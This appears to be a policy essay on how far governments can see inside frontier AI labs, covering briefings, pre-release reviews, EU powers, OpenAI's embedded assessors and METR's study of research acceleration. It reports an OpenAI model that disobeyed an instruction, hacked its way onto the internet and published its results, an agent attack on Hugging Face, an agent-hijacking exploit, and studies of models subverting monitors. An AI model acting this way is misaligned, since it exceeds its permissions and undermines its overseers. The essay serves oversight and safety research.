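In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said it was delaying the release to give others time to adapt, according to Semafor. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies briefed congressional staff about their new models. People in Washington could therefore know that Mythos Preview existed, but most had only Anthropic's description of it.

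OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model made headlines for its results in May 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn the model from internal use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Among other incidents, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI told the public at least ten weeks after it happened. The company has since improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

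The attack on Hugging Face involved another such model, which OpenAI described only as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Outsiders know about these four models because a company announced them or somebody talked to a reporter, so they are a poor sample of what the labs have. The labs may have other models that nobody has mentioned, or these may be nearly all of them, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

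*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies' legal duties apply mainly when they release a system, and that governments lack basic visibility into what the labs use internally. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A single science adviser in the governor's emergency office reviews the reports, and the law sets no minimum for their contents. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside."

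Even a cooperative lab might not have the evidence ready. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the industry has no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and proposes that labs disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether labs test the models they use internally the same way they test the ones they release. If they don't, they may learn what a model can do only by using it. The best evidence would then be scattered through chat logs and engineers' memories, and an inspector might be the first person to put it together.

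The obvious objection to inspection is that labs' internal models are only slightly ahead of their public ones. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, as Kannegieter noted at the time. Labs have since begun releasing models more often. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, puts the interval between releases at three to four months, down from six to nine. A lab that holds back its best model also gives up revenue, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. So a minister who waited for the next release might be only a few months behind.

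How much that matters depends on the speed of progress. Fist and colleagues say that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, a model three months ahead of public models would be about 50% more capable by whatever measure is doubling, and one a year ahead would be more than five times as capable. A three-month lead would matter a great deal to somebody protecting a power grid from the next model, but little to a ten-year retraining plan.

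The gap between labs' internal models and their public ones may also grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, many of them current or former staff of frontier labs. The paper reports 20 of the researchers' views on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models in-house, and a fifth expected public release. These are guesses from a small group, but they are commercially plausible, because a model that speeds up a lab's own research might be worth more to the lab than the subscription revenue it would bring in.

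Some of the relevant evidence stays inside a lab even when it releases its models promptly. The public can test a new model on the day it appears, but can't see how many failed ideas preceded it, how the latest checkpoints of its successor are performing, or how much of the work the lab's models did. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed in July that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders could not have worked that out by using the product. The labs also used to publish more. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published figures in 2022 relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Outsiders could use such papers to make their own projections.

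The second premise is therefore right, and more clearly so for a lab's rate of progress than for its models' capabilities. Most of what a finished model can do becomes public within months, but outsiders learn how fast a lab is progressing only if the lab chooses to tell them.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to conceal

Labs that need to raise money have a reason to sound close to AGI. Kannegieter observed that they already publish many studies that support their fundraising. Labs can also profit from warning about danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinize open ones more closely. A profitable warning can still be sincere, so a financial motive doesn't show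 that the warning is false.

The same labs have reasons to play their progress down. A lab that announced it was a year from AGI would help its competitors, frighten some of its customers and give Senator Sanders an argument for his proposed pause. Labs also resist scrutiny. An early version of SB 53 would have made the reports on internal use public, but the legislature dropped that requirement after companies fiercely opposed it, according to Transformer.

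Officials can't simply discount what labs say, because labs don't always exaggerate. In May OpenAI celebrated what the mathematics model could do, but the public didn't hear until July what else it had done. An official would have been wrong either to dismiss the May announcement as hype or to take it as the full story.

Heavily discounting what the labs say about AGI is also risky. TIME reported that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that insiders and the public differed most on AGI, because the leading companies treated building it as "an entirely serious goal". Washington had mostly dismissed it as marketing. In her written testimony, Toner (2024) called the mismatch "jarring". But being serious about AGI doesn't make insiders good forecasters. At the same hearing, Senator Blumenthal said the latest prediction was one to three years, and the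 first of those years passed without anything that most experts would call AGI.

An honest lab can also be wrong about itself. In September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. They concluded that Congress can't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They were writing about accidents, but labs can also choose which test results to report.

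Outsiders can run public tests themselves, which avoids some of these problems, but the results may be getting less informative. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand "why they're doing what they're doing". Public tests also cover only public models, so the gap described above applies to them too.

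All this establishes the third premise, but it does not show that the remedy must be a government inspector. A law could require labs to answer specific questions and punish false answers, or a private auditor could check the answers on the government's behalf.

### What two White House advisers could see

The most quoted admission of ignorance came from David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Sacks replied on X on 13 September 2026, "I don't see what you see in the lab" (quoted in Townhall, 2026). He said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down.

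Sacks didn't conclude that the government should inspect the labs. He told the two men to slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He suspected they wanted rules that would hold back their competitors, and he rejected the idea that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, was independent enough to police the industry. In his view the labs already have good reasons to be careful, because they would be liable for damage from a serious cyberattack and customers avoid unpredictable products.

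Making labs pay for their own mistakes is a serious alternative to inspection, because the government then doesn't need to know everything that the labs know. It works less well when the damage could exceed what a lab can pay, or when the government has to prepare for something that isn't the lab's fault, such as mass unemployment. Sacks's suspicion that the labs may be bluffing about what they have also supports inspection, contrary to his conclusion, because a visit would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

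People often treat Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, as a witness to what the government secretly knew. In March 2025 Ezra Klein interviewed him for a New York Times podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Lee (2025) writes in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a lot but objected that Klein was far too certain it was imminent.

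In late 2025, Buchanan said on ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and his colleagues had arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses that he believed were sound "but couldn't prove to anyone". He said the strongest technical signal was probably a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which described mathematically how AI performance improves with more computing power. GPT-3, released the same year, gave him further evidence. Based on this evidence, the group pushed for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which the administration adopted in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

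So one of the most consequential AI decisions any government has taken rested largely on a paper that anyone could read. That counts against the third premise, at least for decisions of this type. The group wanted to know whether computing power would keep driving progress, and published research was a good guide to that. It would be a worse guide to how much of OpenAI's research its models did last month.

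Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration had justified the export controls by other uses of the chips, such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the controls made sense whether or not very powerful AI was coming. They are an example of the robust policies that critics of AGI forecasting recommend. But Buchanan had difficulty proving his hypotheses, which is a point in favour of inspection. An official who is right but can't convince her colleagues might get further with evidence from inside a lab, if she is allowed to show it to them.

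### Three alternatives to a verdict

The proposals closest to inspection differ over who should look and what they should look for.

| Proposal | Who would look | What they would examine | What it would show about proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Government staff, perhaps based in the lab | Capabilities, incidents, chip stocks, automation of research | Potentially a lot |
| Fist and colleagues | Mainly the public | The science of AI progress, automation of research, safety practices | Whatever labs agree to publish |
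| Ball | Private auditors under public oversight | Whether labs follow their own safety plans | Very little |

Fist and colleagues believe much of the best information is "inside company walls", and they want most of it published so that outside experts can model the trends. But they oppose legally requiring companies to publish general capability data or details of how far they have automated their research. They would keep mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. Labs would therefore decide for themselves whether to publish the information that bears most directly on how close they are to general intelligence, which is awkward if the third premise is right.

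Two bills would go further in some respects. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that, without prompting, show that they can materially speed up or automate advanced AI research. From such a report, the government would learn that a lab may be about to accelerate its research, without anyone having to define AGI first.

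Ball starts from the same ignorance but trusts officials less. He wrote in February 2026 that society was relying on faith in the labs, and that this was still better than standards designed by "bureaucrats sitting around a table". But he didn't want that faith to be blind, so he proposed a system modeled on financial audits, in which private firms check a company's accounts under rules that a public regulator oversees. He puts the average audit fee at under 0.1% of revenue. Governments don't inspect every company's books themselves, and he sees no need for them to do the equivalent in AI. OpenAI has since made him its head of strategic futures, according to Transformer.

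The analogy works for safety plans, because an auditor can compare what a lab promised with what it did. It works badly for judging how close a lab is to AGI, because there are no accepted rules for what counts as close, as there are in accounting for what counts as revenue. Ball's own forecasts show how valuable a good judgement would be. In his slow case, automated research brings noticeably better models every month or two. In his fast case, it produces something like superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He considers both possible and calls the uncertainty itself the most important fact for policymakers, but an audit of safety plans would do almost nothing to reduce it.

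Barnett comes closest to endorsing direct inspection. He wants compulsory reporting of capabilities, with third-party audits, interviews and resident inspectors as further options. The inspectors would be modelled on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. His reasons are partly technical. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a government can find and monitor them, but running the finished model takes only a few. Nobody can yet prove that a lab has deleted every copy of a model. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because inspectors might not learn of a dangerous model until after the lab had trained it.

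Barnett also doubts that an inspector could give much warning. He argues that nobody knows how to predict what a model will be able to do before a lab trains it, or how to measure whether an existing model could set off dangerous development by itself. Governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. He would still put inspectors in the labs, but he wouldn't have governments wait for their verdict before acting.

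## Forms of access, from a briefing to a desk in the lab

Barnett's resident inspectors don't exist yet, but officials and outside experts can already see more of a frontier lab than the public can, in ways that range from a company presentation to several months in the company's office. How much the official could learn about Altman's claim from each depends on who chooses what she sees, how long she has, what tools she can use, and what she may report afterwards.

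### Briefings and demonstrations

OpenAI and Anthropic gave House staff classified briefings in April 2026. In July, Sam Altman previewed Astra for senators, more than a month before its release. At meetings like these, the company decides what to present. The audience can ask questions but brings no tools, and probably has an hour or two. People at a classified briefing can't repeat what they heard to the public or to colleagues without clearance.

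At a briefing, officials can learn that an unreleased model exists. They can also ask direct questions and notice which ones the company declines to answer. A refusal is hard to interpret, though, because an executive might be hiding a breakthrough, a disappointing result or an ordinary trade secret.

A demonstration can easily mislead, even though it looks like stronger evidence than a presentation. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task 20% of the time. If the lab tries the task ten times beforehand, it has about an 89% chance of at least one success, and it can show the senators a recording of that success. The recording would be genuine, but the senators would probably overestimate the model. They could protect themselves by running a small test, in which they bring their own task, ask for ten attempts in a row and watch all of them.

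### Testing before release

The American centre formerly called CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. In this kind of testing, the government's experts choose the tasks, but the companies decide which models to hand over and when.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because of other protections. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on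 other websites.

The example shows that outside testers can find things a lab has missed, and that they may need more than a first look.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the government's voluntary pre-release reviews, directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) names the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among those responsible.

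A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. These partners get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. An earlier, unsigned draft of the order allowed 90 days, IAPP notes.

The order does not let officials require a review. It states that it creates no compulsory licence or permit, and The Next Web reported that companies can decline to take part without penalty. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and gives officials 60 days to work out the details. OpenAI agreed to take part, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow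 US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*.

The order's main weakness for judging how close labs are to general intelligence is that its threshold concerns cyber skills. A model that could do most of an office's work might fall outside the framework if it were bad at hacking. The benchmarks are also classified, so the American equivalent of a minister could presumably see the results, but an official from another country might not.

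The UK AI Security Institute has had deeper technical access than any customer gets. In 2025 OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with the guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The models without guardrails would probably help an inspector most, because a model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could.

Even this institute can't always finish its checks. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on a later model, GPT-5.5, but the institute was unable to test the final configuration properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is a serious gap in a safety review, but it would matter much less for judging how close a lab is to general intelligence, since a late change to the safeguards needn't change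 what the underlying model can do.

Private evaluators work under similar conditions. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June:

- the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards;
- the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text in which it works through a problem before answering;
- a guide to setting up the software that runs the model on tasks;
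- updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's key claims.

METR used an API to send its own suite of software tasks over the internet to the model, which ran on OpenAI's computers. But it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

Some outside testers also get early checkpoints, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and the company reviews what they write for confidentiality and accuracy. A government official would have an advantage over these testers, because her government could accept limits on what she publishes without accepting limits on what she tells her minister in a confidential memo.

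### Legal powers in the European Union

The European Commission can get some access without a lab's consent. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation the Act requires a model's provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself.

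For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. It sets the deadline and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American testers have no comparable leverage under the voluntary agreements.

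The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already gathered isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Officials must protect trade secrets, so a published account might leave out much of the evidence.

The Act's scope is a bigger obstacle for an inspector, because it mainly covers models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a model that a lab uses only for its own work may never count as having reached it. A provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it could learn this before training ends. The Commission might therefore know that a large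 model is coming without having a clear right to examine it.

Annex XIII of the Act comes close to a test of generality. It lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, and how autonomous it is. An inspector judging how close a lab is to general intelligence would want to know all of this. But the Commission would use the answers to decide which rules apply to the model, and wouldn't have to estimate how much capability is still missing or when the lab might develop it.

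### Two trials inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the lab and can see material that the lab wouldn't send to an outsider. OpenAI hosted two short exercises of roughly this kind in the summer of 2026.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

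If a lab gave a government inspector all its usage logs and a week to read them, she would have to depend on AI tools to find the important parts, and she might not have time to check the results. She could learn more from a longer visit with narrower access.

The second exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

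OpenAI received a 61-page report on the results. The public got a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so a reader can't tell whether the summary leaves out a minor technical detail or something important. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The pledge of employee-level access

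In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic later chose the consulting firm Accenture for its programme.

"Employee-level" access is a demanding standard if the labs mean it literally. Mother Jones reports that in October METR proposed giving evaluators of unreleased models, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. An employee also reads colleagues' messages and hears about failed experiments. An inspector judging how close a lab is to general intelligence might learn more from those messages and conversations than from finished reports, since a lab has little reason to write up ideas that didn't work.

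Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle would give a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It would make little sense for a finding that a lab is two years from AGI, because the lab would have nothing to fix and the delay would only keep governments from preparing.

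### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The work differs a lot from one assessor to another:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
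| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet final |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

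Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-scoring part of post-training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. For this work it will get relevant code and datasets, and the results of training runs, with the models' reasoning and scores where available. It can also query checkpoints from partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

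OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. This rule would give an employee with something awkward to say good reason to keep quiet.

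Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it hears from staff. According to terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, it must either establish the point independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a new model now plans most of her team's experiments. Apollo could look for evidence in the material it is allowed to see, or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but might never learn what the engineer had said.

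Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety case documents, in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. They can also run some of their own tests.

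OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and pays for computing power, but it doesn't pay Transluce for the work. Transluce can request more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

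The public report can't include results about internal-only models. Transluce can work around this fairly well because it is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and it can show their faults using released models. The same restriction would severely weaken a public assessment of how close a lab is to general intelligence, because that assessment would depend heavily on the internal models.

METR's assignment looks narrow but would interest an inspector a good deal. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where METR can query relevant checkpoints and examine records of the model's attempts in training and testing, as well as records from OpenAI's monitoring. METR can choose what to search for and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which Zvi notes included a request to examine internal incidents.

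### How the contracts compare with the pledge

Altman promised employee-like access, but these contracts don't provide it. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI researchers usually stay longer than four months and don't need permission to talk to colleagues about work.

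The assignments are also narrower than an employee's job. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

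OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This seems accurate for the material each assessor is allowed to see, since training records and intermediate checkpoints are far more than a pre-release tester usually gets. But OpenAI has mostly decided in advance where the assessors can look, while Altman's promise implied that they would be free to look around.

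The contracts do improve on the summer's monitoring exercise, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when a restriction affected their conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks, covering more models and how test results influence release decisions. The details aren't final, but if the assessment happens on the terms described, OpenAI will have moved somewhat closer to its promise.

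### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has mostly asked the labs to arrange their own scrutiny. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026 promised internal controls to monitor their AI's capabilities, internal teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams.

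On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
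| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which describes these as deadlines for "four central goals" of the accord. They make the promises easier to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the company hires the auditor, and the committee belongs to the company's own board. The reported terms don't give officials the right to enter a lab, choose a test or read the auditor's findings.

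ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. That may be true. The accord asks for independent assessment of safety controls, a much lower standard than employee-level access, so a company can meet it without granting that access.

The Super Intelligence Force could eventually ask for more. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120-day clock started at that meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of Clayton's three vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

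At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, presumably the council chaired by David Sacks. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The announced topics don't require anyone to show Sacks what the labs have.

Clayton has talked about requiring more from the labs. On 17 October he said that the public wants to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and that government and industry need a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue (MeriTalk, 2026). The Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. As an example of an incident, Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through a State Department website during testing.

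Compulsory reports like that might tell the government about an unreleased model it hadn't known existed. But they would be a patchy guide to how close a lab is to general intelligence, because they depend on something going wrong, and a lab whose models improved rapidly and behaved well would have nothing to report.

### The missing assignment

On their published terms, none of these arrangements asks anyone to judge how close a lab is to general intelligence. Several would produce evidence that bears on it:

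| Arrangement | Question it is meant to answer | Evidence it could provide about proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings to Congress | Whatever the company and its audience choose to discuss | The company's own account of unreleased models |
| US pre-release reviews | Does the model create security risks? | Capabilities of a nearly finished model, mainly in risky fields |
| EU powers | Does the provider comply, and does the model pose systemic risks? | Range of tasks, ability to learn and autonomy |
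| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Do models misbehave, and would OpenAI notice? | Checkpoints, training records and some staff interviews |
| White House Accord | Does the company have working safety controls? | Possibly internal monitoring of capabilities |

Even the UK AI Security Institute has no public instruction to assess how far a particular company is from AGI, though its work on automated AI research comes closest to doing so.

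An expert who examines a model for deception will probably also form an opinion about how close the lab is to general intelligence, even if no one assigned her that question. But she samples the transcripts most likely to contain deception, and they may be a poor sample of the model's ordinary work. She may also have no permission to share her opinion.

METR wouldn't have to change much, because its staff will already have access to checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. They could give an early checkpoint and a late one the same office and research tasks, have professionals grade the results without knowing which checkpoint produced them, and report the difference. OpenAI would have to agree to the extra comparison and let a government see the result.

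## What evidence inside a lab could show

METR has already done something close to this at another lab. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. This study was closer to the official's assignment than the safety reviews are, because it dealt with how fast a lab is approaching general intelligence.

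According to the summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, figures on computing power, internal surveys, forecasts for a future model and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items as too sensitive. It also redacted the public version of the report, removing most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust.

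METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. That range greatly affects a forecast. Birch, the invented lab that was 24 points short of AGI and gaining 12 points a year, would need about 18 months at 1.3 times its old pace and eight months at three times.

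The finding seems to have surprised people who follow the field closely. Zvi writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. METR's experience somewhat supports the fourth premise of the argument for inspection, that people with access judge better than people without it. Access changed the researchers' minds, but nobody can yet check whether their new opinion is more accurate than the old one.

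### Unreleased models and checkpoints

The estimate for Anthropic depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got 1.9 times and attributed the difference to its data on newer, unreleased models. The difference is small, but the newest models also affect the shape of the trend. Zvi thinks someone who saw only public models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic made one big jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. An official relying on public tests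 could therefore be nearly up to date on what AI can do but misjudge how fast it is improving.

The trend is based on only a few new models, though, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

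A lab can also raise an internal model's score by letting it work on a problem for far longer than a customer would pay for, even if the model is no better than earlier ones. The inspector should therefore give old and new models the same tasks and the same budget for each task. She should also allow for the unfinished training of early checkpoints. One that does badly at office work may only need the post-training that the lab has already scheduled.

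### Perplexity and other training-progress data

During pretraining, engineers measure how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI published some of these measurements for its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that labs should use such measurements to compare their progress and agree on limits.

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model didn't train on and look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that really came next. Over *N* tokens, they calculate

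log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A perfect predictor would score zero, and lower is better. The measure is also called cross-entropy loss. Pachocki gave approximate values for several models. If he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, they convert into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
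|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

This number is especially valuable to an inspector because a lab can measure it throughout pretraining, long before the model can do anything useful. If a half-trained model predicts better than its predecessor did at the same stage, the finished model will probably be stronger too.

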